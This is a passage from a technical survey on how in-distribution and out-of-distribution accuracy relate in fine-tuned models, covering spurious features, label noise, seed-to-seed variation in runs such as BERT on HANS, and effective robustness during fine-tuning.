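The slope a/c is the same for every classifier. The last factor is the cosine of the angle between the weights and the random direction u. If the weights do not depend on u, this cosine is typically around 1/√d, so with many dimensions the last term almost disappears and all classifiers fall near one line.

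In a simulation with 100,000 dimensions, Miller and colleagues set a = 0.7, b = 0.5 and c = 1. With these values, the theory predicts an OOD accuracy of about 76% for a classifier with 84% ID accuracy, and about 92% for one with 98%. Linear classifiers trained in different ways matched the prediction. Nearest-neighbour classifiers and other nonlinear models followed the same line, although the theorem does not cover them.

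The line depends on u being unrelated to the weights. If an adversary picks u after seeing the classifiers, the cosine can be large even in high dimensions. If the pretraining data contain information about u, the weights may partly align with it, which makes the last term positive and lifts the model above the line. This is one way a pretrained network could begin fine-tuning with positive effective robustness.

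A change in the covariance of the noise also breaks the line. Suppose that the noise has covariance matrix Σ, so that some directions are noisier than others, and that the shift adds independent noise with variance t² to every entry. Then

probit(acc_in) = θ·m / √(θᵀΣθ)

probit(acc_out) = θ·m / √(θᵀΣθ + t²‖θ‖²).

The ratio between the two now depends on θ. For example, suppose one feature has a mean of 1 and a noise variance of 1, and a second, much fainter feature has a mean of 0.1 and a noise variance of 0.01. A classifier that uses either feature alone has 84% ID accuracy. After the shift adds noise with a variance of 1 to both features, accuracy falls to 76% for the classifier that uses the strong feature and 54% for the one that uses the faint feature. Two models with the same validation accuracy therefore end up 22 points apart, even though neither feature is spurious.

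If the shift instead multiplies the whole of Σ by a constant, every classifier's probit accuracy shrinks by the same factor and the linear relationship returns. Miller and colleagues tested this prediction using noise with the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images, which restored most of the linear fit. This supports the theory well because they derived the prediction from the model before creating the shift to check it, but the test covers only one kind of artificial noise.

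In this setting, ridge regularization, a penalty on large weights, improves effective robustness. A faint feature needs a large weight to influence the prediction, so the penalty favours features that survive added noise. Weight decay, which plays a similar role in training neural networks, seemed to affect the line for fine-tuned models on iWildCam, but there is no evidence that it did so for the same reason.

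### A core feature and a spurious one

A smaller example can produce a rising line, a spread and a trade-off from the same ingredients. Suppose a task has two classes and a model sees two features, each of which points to one class. The core feature is right 80% of the time in every setting. The spurious feature is right with probability s, which can change under shift. Given the true label, the two features make mistakes independently. When they agree, the model predicts the class they both point to. When they disagree, it follows the spurious feature with probability w.

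The model is right in three situations: both features are right, only the spurious one is right and the model follows it, or only the core one is right and the model follows that. Adding the probabilities gives

acc = 0.8s + w · 0.2s + (1 − w) · 0.8(1 − s) = 0.80 + w(s − 0.80).

The table shows what happens as reliance on the spurious feature rises from w = 0 to w = 1.

| Spurious feature right, ID then OOD | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | As w goes from 0 to 1 | Pattern |
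|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 85% | 0.80 + 0.10w | 0.80 + 0.05w | ID 80% to 90%, OOD 80% to 85% | Rising line |
| 80%, 40% | 0.80 | 0.80 − 0.40w | ID stays at 80%, OOD 80% to 40% | Vertical spread |
| 90%, 40% | 0.80 + 0.10w | 0.80 − 0.40w | ID 80% to 90%, OOD 80% to 40% | Trade-off |

When the spurious feature's reliability, s, falls from 90% to 85% under shift, models that depend on it still do better on the shifted data because it remains more reliable than the core feature, which is 80% reliable. If s is above 80% in distribution but below 80% under shift, the trend changes direction and the two accuracies trade off. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* describes a condition that fits this pattern, in which the spurious feature's link to the label reverses or becomes much weaker. In this example the link doesn't have to reverse, since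 s only has to fall below 80%.

The vertical spread is a case of underspecification, which *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) identifies as a key reason why models fail in real use. When the spurious feature is right 80% of the time in distribution, every value of w gives the same validation accuracy. A model with w = 0 is the best under shift, but its validation accuracy is no higher than that of the others.

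The trade-off is a case of misspecification, a term that Teney and colleagues introduced as an extension of underspecification. The highest ID accuracy requires w = 1 and the highest OOD accuracy requires w = 0, so no model achieves both. D'Amour and colleagues call the same conflict a structural failure. In their example, a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photograph did not show, in which case a model with the best possible ID accuracy would have to use the ink, even though unexamined patients have no marks.

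D'Amour and colleagues argue that many perception tasks have no such conflict, because the relevant parts of the image are enough to determine the label almost with certainty. In the example, this means raising the core feature's reliability from 80% to nearly 100%, which leaves a spurious feature almost no room to improve ID accuracy. The spurious feature can still match the core feature in distribution and fail under shift, so models with similar ID accuracy can still differ in OOD accuracy. This fits the survey by Wenzel and colleagues, where vertical lines mostly appeared at close to 100% ID accuracy.

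More training data from the same source would not remove misspecification. If the spurious feature predicts the label correctly 90% of the time in that source, a larger sample only estimates that 90% more precisely. Teney and colleagues argue that this applies to scaling in general, because a biased source covers the world unevenly however many examples it supplies. They also prove a version of the trade-off for linear regression, in which adding a spurious feature to the model lowers ID error and raises OOD error if the link between spurious features and the target changes enough under shift.

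The two cases can be hard to tell apart in practice. Suppose the spurious feature is right 81% of the time in distribution and 40% under shift. ID accuracy is then 0.80 + 0.01w, so a model that relies completely on the spurious feature (w = 1) gains one point in distribution and loses 40 under shift. Strictly, this is misspecification. But on a validation set of 1,000 examples, the standard error of an accuracy near 80% is about 1.3 points, and a scatter plot of such models would look like a vertical line. A developer could gain up to 40 points of OOD accuracy by giving up at most one point of ID accuracy, but validation accuracy would give little indication of this.

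### Label noise and nuisance features

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes another way a negative correlation can arise, starting with wrong labels in the training data. In its theory, a few signal features fully determine the correct label. The shift changes only the other features, called nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the label. A classifier that used only the signal features would therefore be right on every example, before and after the shift.

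To fit wrong labels, a classifier has to give weight to nuisance features that happen to distinguish the mislabelled examples, because the signal features indicate the correct answer. These weights may do little harm in distribution, but under shift they can push the classifier's score across the boundary between the classes.

The main theorem puts a lower bound on how often this happens. It considers a linear classifier that gives non-zero weight to n nuisance features, and an example that the classifier puts in the positive class. Three conditions must hold:

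- Each of the n weights has a size between τ and M.
- The average shift pushes against the weights. The parameter γ measures how strongly it does so per unit of weight.
- The example's original score is no higher than nτγ.

Let C be the highest positive score that the classifier gives, and let σ now measure the random variation of the shift in each feature. Then the probability that the shift moves the example out of the positive class is at least

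1 − exp(−n(τγ − C/n)² / (2σ²M²)).

This happens because the shift's n small effects all lower the score, together reducing it by at least nτγ on average, while the random part grows only like √n. For example, if every nuisance weight has size 0.1 and the shift moves each feature by 0.25 in the harmful direction, 40 nuisance features are enough to cancel the highest score of 1 on average. With 100 features and the small random variation used in the simulations, misclassification is practically certain.

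Sanyal and colleagues tested the mechanism on data with 300 features, only one of which carried signal, and flipped 20% of the training labels. Larger training sets improved ID accuracy whether or not they contained wrong labels. They also improved OOD accuracy when the labels were clean, but reduced it when the labels were noisy, because the classifier had more wrong labels to fit and used more nuisance features, with larger weights. Across training-set sizes, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was positive without noise and became nearly inverse as noise increased.

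This negative correlation can arise without misspecification. In the theory, the classifier that uses only signal features is best on both distributions. The two accuracies move apart because a classifier trained on more data learns more about the signal but also has more label errors to memorize. A falling trend across models therefore does not prove that high ID accuracy and high OOD accuracy are incompatible. Cleaner labels or a different training method might improve both.

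However, the simulated shift is much more harmful than an ordinary change of data source. Sanyal and colleagues set its direction separately for each trained classifier, moving nearly every nuisance feature against the sign of the classifier's weight on that feature. This resembles the adversarial shift that breaks the linear relationship between the two accuracies in the Gaussian model. When they varied the angle between the average shift and the most harmful direction, the correlation was negative below 45° and became more positive as the angle approached 90°. In about 300 dimensions, a random direction is usually within a few degrees of 90° from any fixed direction. Sanyal and colleagues argue that exact orthogonality is unlikely and that a slight misalignment is enough, but their simulation suggests that a random shift would rarely produce a negative correlation.

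Spurious features make a harmful alignment between a classifier's weights and the distribution shift more plausible. The classifier gives such a feature weight because it predicts the label in training, so if the shift reverses that association, the weight pushes predictions toward the wrong label. Weights that come from memorizing random errors have no such connection to how the data changes from one hospital or camera to another.

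The experiments on images combined spurious features with label noise. In Colored MNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits, the task was to tell whether a digit was below five. Colour matched the label for 35% of the images in one training group and 70% in another, but only 10% in the OOD test set. Sanyal and colleagues trained small networks of different widths until each one fitted every training label. ID and OOD accuracy rose together at low levels of label noise and moved in opposite directions at high levels.

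Their other experiment is closer to ordinary fine-tuning. They fine-tuned more than 400 ResNet and DenseNet models, pretrained on ImageNet, on a five-class version of FMoW. In 90% of the training images, the class matched a particular region of the world. When they corrupted each label with probability 0.5 and the networks fitted all the labels, ID and OOD accuracy were negatively correlated. The correlation was positive for networks that fitted the whole training set with clean labels. It was also positive, but weaker, for networks that did not fit all the noisy labels because of early stopping, stronger regularization or smaller width.

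The comparison between clean and noisy labels is controlled, so it is good evidence that label noise can reverse the trend in fine-tuned networks. The comparison between complete and incomplete fitting is weaker evidence, since the networks also differed in width, regularization and training length. Sanyal and colleagues report evidence that the reversal required both the noise and the link between region and class. A noise level of 0.5 is very high, and the experiment doesn't establish how much noise would be enough to reverse the trend in a dataset with occasional labelling errors.

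### How far the theories apply to fine-tuned networks

Fine-tuned copies of one network plausibly meet only some of these assumptions. Low dominance in distribution is the easiest to accept, at least for accurate models. Closeness is plausible for a re-created test set, but there is no general reason to expect it on data from a new hospital. The Gaussian model assumes that the weights contain no information about the shift, which is reasonable for a network trained from scratch on the task data but doubtful for one pretrained on a large and varied collection.

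The linear theories apply most directly to linear probing, where training changes only a linear layer on top of fixed features. Full fine-tuning also changes the features, and a separate theory of feature distortion describes the damage this can do. Large networks can memorize an entire training set, including its wrong labels, but a short fine-tuning run may stop well before that point.

None of the theories predicts the sign of the relation on a new dataset from ID data alone. The two-feature example shows why this is impossible without further assumptions. The rising line and the trade-off come from identical ID data, in which the core feature is right 80% of the time and the spurious one 90%. The models also have the same ID accuracies and dominance probabilities in both cases. The cases differ only in how often the spurious feature is right under shift (85% or 40%), which cannot be measured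 on a validation set from the original source.

Knowing the size of the shift would not be enough to predict whether the two accuracies move together, either. Teney and colleagues propose an informal ordering, in which mild shifts give a rising line, larger ones a spread and then a trade-off, and extreme ones a flat line at low OOD accuracy. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, because a larger shift is likely to make more features misleading. But the line still rises if the spurious feature goes from 99% to 85%, while a much smaller change, from 82% to 78%, produces a trade-off. Teney and colleagues conclude that nobody can know in advance where a task falls in their ordering.

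The sign can also change within a single run. Let r be the accuracy the model gets from the core feature, which may improve during training. The earlier formula becomes

acc = (1 − w)r + ws.

Suppose the spurious feature predicts the correct label 90% of the time in distribution and 40% under shift. A model with r = 0.6 and w = 0.2 has 66% ID and 56% OOD accuracy. If training first improves the model's use of the core feature, raising r to 0.8, these rise to 82% and 72%. If training then raises w to 0.8, ID accuracy reaches 88% and OOD accuracy falls to 48%. The two accuracies rise together and then separate, although the data and the shift never change. The formula does not specify the order in which a network learns the two features, or how much w varies between runs that start from the same pretrained weights.

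## Repeated fine-tuning runs that differ only in random seed

Fine-tuning one pretrained model many times and changing only the random seed directly measures the spread in OOD accuracy, because the architecture, settings and pretraining are the same in every run. ID accuracy can still differ between runs, so the experimenter has to measure it too. If ID accuracy barely varies while OOD accuracy varies a lot, the data and settings do not determine how the model behaves under shift.

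### What a seed changes

The seed controls the new head's starting weights, the order of the examples, and dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of the network at each training step. The pretrained weights are the same in every run, and the head is a tiny part of the network, so two runs begin with almost the same network.

Very small initial differences between networks can grow during training. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained small networks from scratch on CIFAR-10, using separate seeds for the starting weights, the data order and the random image alterations. After 64 epochs, varying only the starting weights gave a standard deviation of 0.158 percentage points in test accuracy, compared with 0.160 when all three varied. Multiplying a single weight by 1.001 at the start had nearly the same effect as changing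 every seed. After 128 epochs, the altered and original networks disagreed on 5.14% of test images, while networks with different seeds disagreed on 5.19%.

The separate sources of randomness mattered more in short runs. At four epochs, varying only the starting weights reduced the standard deviation from 0.45 to 0.38 points. Fine-tuning often lasts only a few epochs, so the spread may depend on which sources a study varies.

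### One hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times for three epochs each. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the head and the order of the examples.

The task was natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The training data came from MNLI (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference), a large collection of labelled sentence pairs. ID accuracy was accuracy on 9,815 MNLI pairs not used in training.

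McCoy and colleagues measured OOD accuracy on HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a set of sentence pairs that tests for shortcuts a model is likely to learn from MNLI. One shortcut, the lexical overlap heuristic, is to assume that a premise implies any hypothesis made from the same words. It fails on "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". The shortcuts give the right answer on half of HANS and the wrong answer on the rest. HANS has two labels, implied and not implied, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

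All 100 models had between 83.6% and 84.8% accuracy on MNLI. On the HANS pairs where the lexical overlap heuristic fails, their accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. The table shows the five kinds of sentence in that group.

| What the hypothesis gets wrong | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps subject and object | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 points |
| Misreads a prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 points |
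| Misreads a relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% | 14 points |
| Misreads a conjunction | 12% | 72% | 45% | 15 points |
| Reverses a passive sentence | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 point |

Every run failed on passives, and performance was fairly consistent across seeds in the other main categories of HANS. On the pairs where lexical overlap gives the right answer, all the models scored between 93% and 98%.

The 50-point range covers only half of the lexical overlap test. A model that answers "implied" to everything gets 0% on this half and 100% on the other, so some of the variation may come from how readily a model gives that answer. Over both halves, the range would be about half as wide. HANS is an artificial test that McCoy and colleagues chose because it exposes shortcuts, so the range does not show how much the models would differ on ordinary text from a new source.

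### Spread or test-set noise

Even equally good runs would differ somewhat in test accuracy, because each test set is a limited sample. Jordan demonstrated this by splitting the CIFAR-10 test set in half and comparing 60,000 fully trained networks on the two halves. The quarter of runs that scored best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so most of the apparent differences in quality were due to chance performance on particular images.

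Jordan also derived an estimate of the variance that would remain on an unlimited test set. Let n be the number of test examples and pᵢ the share of runs that get example i right. The estimate is

true variance = n/(n − 1) · [variance of test accuracy − (1/n²) Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)].

The sum is the variance that would arise if each run's mistakes on different examples were independent. If the observed variance is larger, some runs do better than others on many examples at once.

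The correction can be large or small for fine-tuned language models. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on MRPC, a task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. For the smaller model, the standard deviation on the test set was 0.80 points, but the estimated true standard deviation was 0.21. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08. Repeatedly fine-tuning the smaller model and keeping the best run on the validation set would mostly select for luck, while doing the same with the larger model would find runs that really are better in distribution.

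The same reasoning applies to the 100 BERT models. On average, two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the MNLI examples, so at most 6.9% of examples were ones that one model got right and the other got wrong. The average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is half that share, or at most 0.0345. With 9,815 examples, independent mistakes could produce a standard deviation in accuracy of up to 0.19 points. At that maximum, 100 equally good runs would typically span about 0.9 points, so most of the 1.2-point range on MNLI could be noise.

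Sampling noise cannot explain the range of accuracies on HANS. HANS has 1,000 test pairs for sentences that swap subject and object. With a mean accuracy of 19%, independent mistakes on those pairs would give a standard deviation of at most 1.2 points across runs, but the observed standard deviation was 17 points.

The true spread can be larger under distribution shift, even when it is nearly zero in distribution. Jordan trained 1,000 ResNet-18 networks from scratch on ImageNet and applied the same correction. The estimated standard deviation was 0.034 points on the original validation set, 0.071 on ImageNetV2, and 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch, which consists of drawings. It was about 0.18 on both ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renderings, and ObjectNet, a set of photographs taken from unusual viewpoints.

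These differences are real but small. Given a spread of 0.257 points, Jordan expects about one pair in every 50 runs to differ by more than a point on the drawings. Runs that did well on one test set also had little advantage on the others. Accuracy on one explained less than 1% of the variation on another, except between ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, which both contain many sketches, where it explained 14%. A seed that does well under one shift is therefore not necessarily a good choice for another.

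### Repeated runs in vision, language and pathology

D'Amour and colleagues looked for underspecification by training groups of models that differed only in seed, checking that their ordinary test accuracy was similar, and comparing them on "stress tests" that measure other kinds of behaviour.

"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" compares 30 fine-tuned copies of BiT, a large pretrained image network, and 50 ResNet-50 networks trained from scratch. Within each group, accuracy varied much more on some stress tests, such as corrupted images, than on ordinary ImageNet images. The paper uses permutation tests to check that the variation was more than noise. The BiT result is more relevant here because it shows that sharing pretrained weights does not remove the spread in vision models.

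D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times. The resulting 100 models again had similar accuracy on MNLI but differed much more on HANS. Some of this variation may come from pretraining, unlike in the experiment by McCoy and colleagues, where all the models started from the same pretrained weights. Only differences among the 20 models fine-tuned from the same pretrained version isolate the effect of the fine-tuning seed.

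Camelyon17, the tumour-detection task, is an example in which the OOD data come from a real new hospital. Koh and colleagues normally ran three seeds per dataset but used ten for this one because the results varied so much. When they chose settings using ID validation data, accuracy averaged 98.7% on ID data, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 65.8% at the new hospital, with a standard deviation of 4.9 points. The ten runs used one architecture and one set of settings, so the 4.9-point standard deviation reflects the effect of the seed rather than the differences between types of model that Miller and colleagues found on the same data.

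*Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) describes the baseline as a DenseNet-121 trained from scratch, so these were not fine-tuning runs, and the seed set all the starting weights rather than only those of a new head. In that paper's own run, accuracy was 96.6% in distribution, but 78.7% at one unfamiliar hospital and 67.3% at another. The choice of test hospital can therefore matter as much as the choice of seed.

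The about 85,000 patches in the Camelyon17 test set come from only ten slides. The ten runs clearly differ on these slides, but they might differ less on more slides from the same hospital, since a run that does badly on one slide could do well on another.

### Separate regions of weight space

McCoy and colleagues suggested that training has many equally attractive places to stop, and that the seed decides which one a run reaches. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, tested this idea on the same 100 models. If θ_A and θ_B are the weights of two models, then the weights

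θ_α = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B

move in a straight line from one model to the other as α goes from 1 to 0. At several points along this line, Juneja and colleagues measured the loss, the error score that training tries to reduce. If the loss stays low, the two models lie in the same region, or basin. If it rises in between, a barrier separates them.

In the first comparison, the five models that did best on the lexical overlap part of HANS were well connected to each other, as were the five that did worst, but barriers separated the two groups. The barriers appeared in the loss on ordinary MNLI data, so finding them did not require OOD examples.

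Juneja and colleagues then measured the largest barrier on any stretch of the line between each pair of models and grouped the models by these values, which produced two clusters. The 12 models in the smaller cluster behaved as if each sentence were an unordered collection of words. The models in the larger cluster were more sensitive to sentence structure but still used shortcuts based on it.

The researchers repeated the analysis on two other tasks. In QQP (Quora Question Pairs), the model judges whether two questions are duplicates, and the OOD set, PAWS-QQP, contains pairs with rearranged words. In CoLA, the model judges whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable, and the OOD sentences come from different linguistics papers. The F1 score and the Matthews correlation are alternatives to accuracy for tasks where one class is more common.

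| Task and measure | ID, larger cluster | ID, smaller cluster | OOD, larger cluster | OOD, smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI and HANS lexical overlap, accuracy | 84.4% | 83.9% | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| QQP and PAWS-QQP, F1 | 0.879 | 0.872 | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| CoLA, Matthews correlation | 0.601 | 0.600 | 0.537 | 0.576 |

Only MNLI shows a large OOD difference between two groups of models. The gap on PAWS-QQP is about one point, and the smaller CoLA cluster contains just one of 48 models. The link between basins and behaviour under distribution shift is therefore well supported for MNLI but only tentative for the other tasks.

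The MNLI clusters also differ slightly in accuracy on MNLI itself. The most accurate model in the smaller cluster scored below the larger cluster's average, so choosing the run with the highest validation accuracy would have avoided the models that ignore word order. However, this result is less convincing because Juneja and colleagues used the same validation set to measure accuracy and to find the clusters.

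Avoiding the smaller cluster would still leave most of the uncertainty. Within the larger cluster, HANS accuracy had a standard deviation of 11 points, while MNLI accuracy varied by only 0.2. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes dividing the models by HANS accuracy as essentially equivalent to dividing them by connectivity. Juneja and colleagues describe a more gradual relationship, in which models near the boundary between the clusters behave a little like models in the other cluster.

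With further training on QQP, some models near the boundary between the clusters moved towards the larger one, but those near the centre of either cluster became more firmly established there. Early measurements might therefore show which strategy a run will end up using, although Juneja and colleagues did not develop a practical test for this.

How far the finding extends beyond BERT is uncertain. Juneja and colleagues repeated the experiment with RoBERTa, which has the same architecture but longer pretraining. The RoBERTa models did better on HANS and did not form clear clusters, though the barriers between them were about as high as those between the BERT models. RoBERTa also differs from BERT in its pretraining objective and settings, so the comparison cannot establish that longer pretraining caused the different results.

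*Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, draws on such results to propose that when a model is pretrained until it has nearly stopped improving, one set of features stands out as the most useful and every fine-tuning run adopts it. The post predicts that fine-tuned copies of large language models will differ more, because these models usually see their training data only once, which it compares to BERT's shorter pretraining.

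The evidence for this is thin. According to the post, a supporting study of T5, another language model, used only one pair of models for each experiment. Connectivity is also an indirect measure of OOD behaviour. In earlier work cited by Juneja and colleagues, image networks fine-tuned from the same weights generally shared a basin, yet the BiT runs differed on stress tests. If those runs also shared a basin, then runs can differ out of distribution without being in separate basins. A direct test would be to fine-tune a newer model several times and measure the OOD accuracy of each run.

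### Six runs of a speech model

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, repeatedly fine-tuned Granite-Speech-2B, a model that transcribes speech, changing only the random seed between runs. An encoder processes the sound, a projector compresses the result into a shorter sequence, and a language model with about two billion weights turns that sequence into text. Ginjala and colleagues trained only the projector and a small set of weights added to the language model.

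Ginjala and colleagues trained six copies of the released model for one epoch on 460 hours of clear recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of people reading audiobooks, and kept the final checkpoint of each. All six started with the same trainable weights and no new head, so the seed could not affect the starting point. The out-of-distribution data came from Common Voice, a collection of recordings by many volunteers.

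Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. The six runs were within 0.04 percentage points of each other on held-out LibriSpeech recordings but spanned 8.57 points on Common Voice. Part of the increase comes from Common Voice being harder, but a harder LibriSpeech test set produced much less variation. Relative to the average error rate, the standard deviation was 1.1% on the easier LibriSpeech recordings, 4.7% on the harder ones and 18.6% on Common Voice.

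The run with the lowest error on the easier LibriSpeech recordings had the highest error on Common Voice. This is weak evidence of a trade-off. The six runs' ID error rates spanned only 0.04 points, or four words in 10,000, so their ranking may be mostly noise. Even if the ID and OOD rankings were unrelated, the run with the best ID result would still have the worst OOD result one time in six. Still, the result shows that choosing a run by ID accuracy can give the worst OOD model of the group.

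To test whether dropout caused the variation, Ginjala and colleagues repeated four of the runs without it and measured fairness, meaning how evenly errors were distributed across groups of speakers. Their main fairness measure was the difference between the highest and lowest error rates among ethnic groups, divided by the overall error rate. Without dropout, the standard deviation of this measure across seeds was still 78% of its value with dropout. For three other fairness measures, it was 92% to 96%.

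Dropout is therefore not needed to produce most of the spread. Data order is then the likely main cause. But Ginjala and colleagues did not force the graphics processors to perform every calculation in the same order, so tiny rounding differences could also have separated the runs, as Jordan's experiment with a single altered weight suggests. The test also does not show that dropout alone would have little effect, because in long runs any one source of randomness can produce nearly the full variation.

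Ginjala and colleagues replicated the main result using a version of the model with an eight-billion-parameter decoder. Three seeds spanned 0.06 points on LibriSpeech and 2.66 on Common Voice. The out-of-distribution range is smaller partly because there were fewer runs, since six draws from the same distribution typically span about 1.5 times as much as three. The rest of the difference could mean that the larger model is more consistent, but three runs are too few to establish that.

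The researchers tested three seeds at each of three levels of audio compression in the projector. For the main fairness measure, the seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation and compression for 8.3%. For similar measures of age and gender, compression accounted for about 90%.

The seed produced more variation than compression in 23 of 30 combinations of speaker grouping and fairness measure when the training set had 460 hours of speech, but in only six when it had 960 hours, including less clear recordings. These counts are relative to compression, so they do not measure how much seed variation itself fell. Going from 100 to 460 hours of clear recordings had increased the variation between seeds by a factor of 1.37, so more data of the same kind alone does not explain the improvement.

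Adding utterances to a test set reduces noise but not true differences between runs. Ginjala and colleagues expanded their accent test set from 2,333 to 8,998 utterances. The confidence interval for one model's fairness score became nine times narrower, but the standard deviation between seeds barely changed, from 1.273 to 1.219. A confidence interval from a single run therefore omits most of the uncertainty about what another run would give.

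### Comparing methods when seeds matter

Many papers compare a new training method with an old one using a single run of each. Testing the two resulting models on enough relevant data can show which model is better. To show that the new method is better, researchers also have to account for the models that other seeds would have produced.

Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, simulated this problem for medical imaging. They extended an existing estimate of the probability that the method with the higher score is actually no better. For image segmentation, where a model outlines an organ or tumour, their uncertainty about the difference between methods A and B is

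SE² = SE_test² + δ_A² + δ_B².

SE_test is the standard error from the limited test set, and δ_A and δ_B are the standard deviations between seeds for methods A and B. A larger test set reduces only SE_test. If δ_A and δ_B are both one point, the standard error of the difference between the methods cannot fall below about 1.4 points. Even with unlimited test data, a one-point lead would have a 24% chance of being false. The lead would have to be about 2.3 points to reduce that chance to 5%.

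Real test sets are limited in size, so the lead must be larger. With one point of seed variation, Sanchez and colleagues found that a confident claim generally required a lead of more than three points. On classification test sets with fewer than 300 cases, even a six-point lead left more than a 5% chance of a false claim.

These simulations may overstate the problem for data from the original source. Sanchez and colleagues took their estimate of seed variation from earlier studies with test sets of 16 to 188 cases, where standard deviations ranged from 0.2 to 2.4 points. On such small test sets, some of the variation between seeds is test-set noise, which SE_test already includes, so the formula may count it twice. The researchers also expect less variation on larger test sets.

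A one-point threshold may be far too low for data from a new source. Ginjala and colleagues propose interpreting a difference between two single runs only if it exceeds 2.77 times the standard deviation between seeds. On Camelyon17, where that standard deviation was 4.9 points, the threshold would be 13.6 points of OOD accuracy. Averaging ten runs of each method would reduce it to 4.3 points.

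## Vision models tracked through a fine-tuning run

Researchers save checkpoints during a fine-tuning run and test each one on both ID and OOD data to see how the gap between the two accuracies develops. The final models of several runs show only the size of the gap at the end.

This method helped explain a puzzle about pretrained image models. Among the more accurate models that Taori and colleagues tested, those furthest above the line had mostly trained on far more data than the standard ImageNet training set, yet most models trained on that much data had no effective robustness. Taori and colleagues tested only finished models. Andreassen and colleagues found that pretrained models commonly rise above the line partway through fine-tuning and return to it, or close to it, by the end.

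### Testing after every epoch

Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned networks on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet and tested them after each epoch. For CIFAR-10 they used six networks pretrained on ImageNet, ranging from AlexNet, an early and fairly simple design, to a Wide ResNet. For both tasks they also used BiT networks of three sizes. Some of these were pretrained on ImageNet, some on ImageNet-21k (a larger collection with many more classes), and some on JFT (Google's internal collection of 300 million images). The OOD data were CIFAR-10.1 for the CIFAR-10 task, and ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-R for the ImageNet task.

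In runs that started from pretrained weights, effective robustness began near zero, peaked, and then faded as ID accuracy approached its final level. Networks that started from random weights stayed close to the line throughout. The pattern was similar across learning rates and two loss functions, whether the researchers trained the whole network or only the head.

The six smaller networks give the fairest comparison between pretrained and random starting weights, because Andreassen and colleagues trained every weight in both cases and averaged five runs of each. They used linear probing on the pretrained BiT networks, while the BiT networks with random weights had to learn all their features and were trained only once each.

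In-distribution and OOD accuracy both kept rising as effective robustness declined, but OOD accuracy rose more slowly than the line predicts. The last checkpoints were therefore closer to the line than those where effective robustness peaked, but more accurate on shifted images.

The effective robustness left at the end of fine-tuning depended on the OOD test set. Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned the largest BiT network on ImageNet and tested each checkpoint on all three OOD sets. By the end, the network was within about a point of the line on ImageNetV2 but still clearly above it on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. Its accuracy on those two sets levelled off at around 60%, and the researchers could not explain why ImageNetV2 was different.

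### How the measure shapes the curve

Part of the rise and fall comes from the definition of effective robustness. A model that lost nothing under shift would always have the same accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 as on CIFAR-10. For such a model, the table uses the line that Andreassen and colleagues fitted for these two datasets, which has a slope of 0.8318 and an intercept of −0.4736 on the logit scale.

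| Accuracy on both test sets | OOD accuracy given by the line | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.1% | 0.9 points |
| 50% | 38.4% | 11.6 points |
| 70% | 55.8% | 14.2 points |
| 95% | 87.8% | 7.2 points |
| 99% | 96.6% | 2.4 points |

Even this ideal model would show a peak. A network with a new head starts at about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which leaves almost no room above the line. That room grows as the head learns the classes and shrinks again at high accuracy.

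To correct for this, Andreassen and colleagues divided each checkpoint's effective robustness by the room available at its ID accuracy. The resulting share mostly declined during fine-tuning, without the same peak, so the early rise is largely a product of the measure. A lack of room can't explain the later decline, when the models returned to the line, because 7.2 points of room remain even at 95% accuracy.

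A useless program can also have high effective robustness in the middle of the accuracy range. Suppose a program tosses a coin for each image. On heads it uses a model on the line, with 95% ID and 87.8% OOD accuracy, and on tails it guesses one of the ten classes at random. Its accuracy is 52.5% ID and 48.9% OOD. The line gives 40.4% OOD accuracy at that ID accuracy, so the program has an effective robustness of 8.5 points. Andreassen and colleagues discuss such mixtures and note that they cannot have both high effective robustness and high ID accuracy.

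Networks trained from scratch stay on the trend line between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy as they pass through the same middle range, so the peak in pretrained networks reflects something they learned in pretraining. The peak's height is still a poor guide to how useful a checkpoint would be.

### What raises the peak

Larger networks generally had higher peaks. This was clearest among the BiT networks, which share a basic design and differ in depth and width. The Wide ResNet also peaked higher than AlexNet on CIFAR-10, but those two networks differ in more than size.

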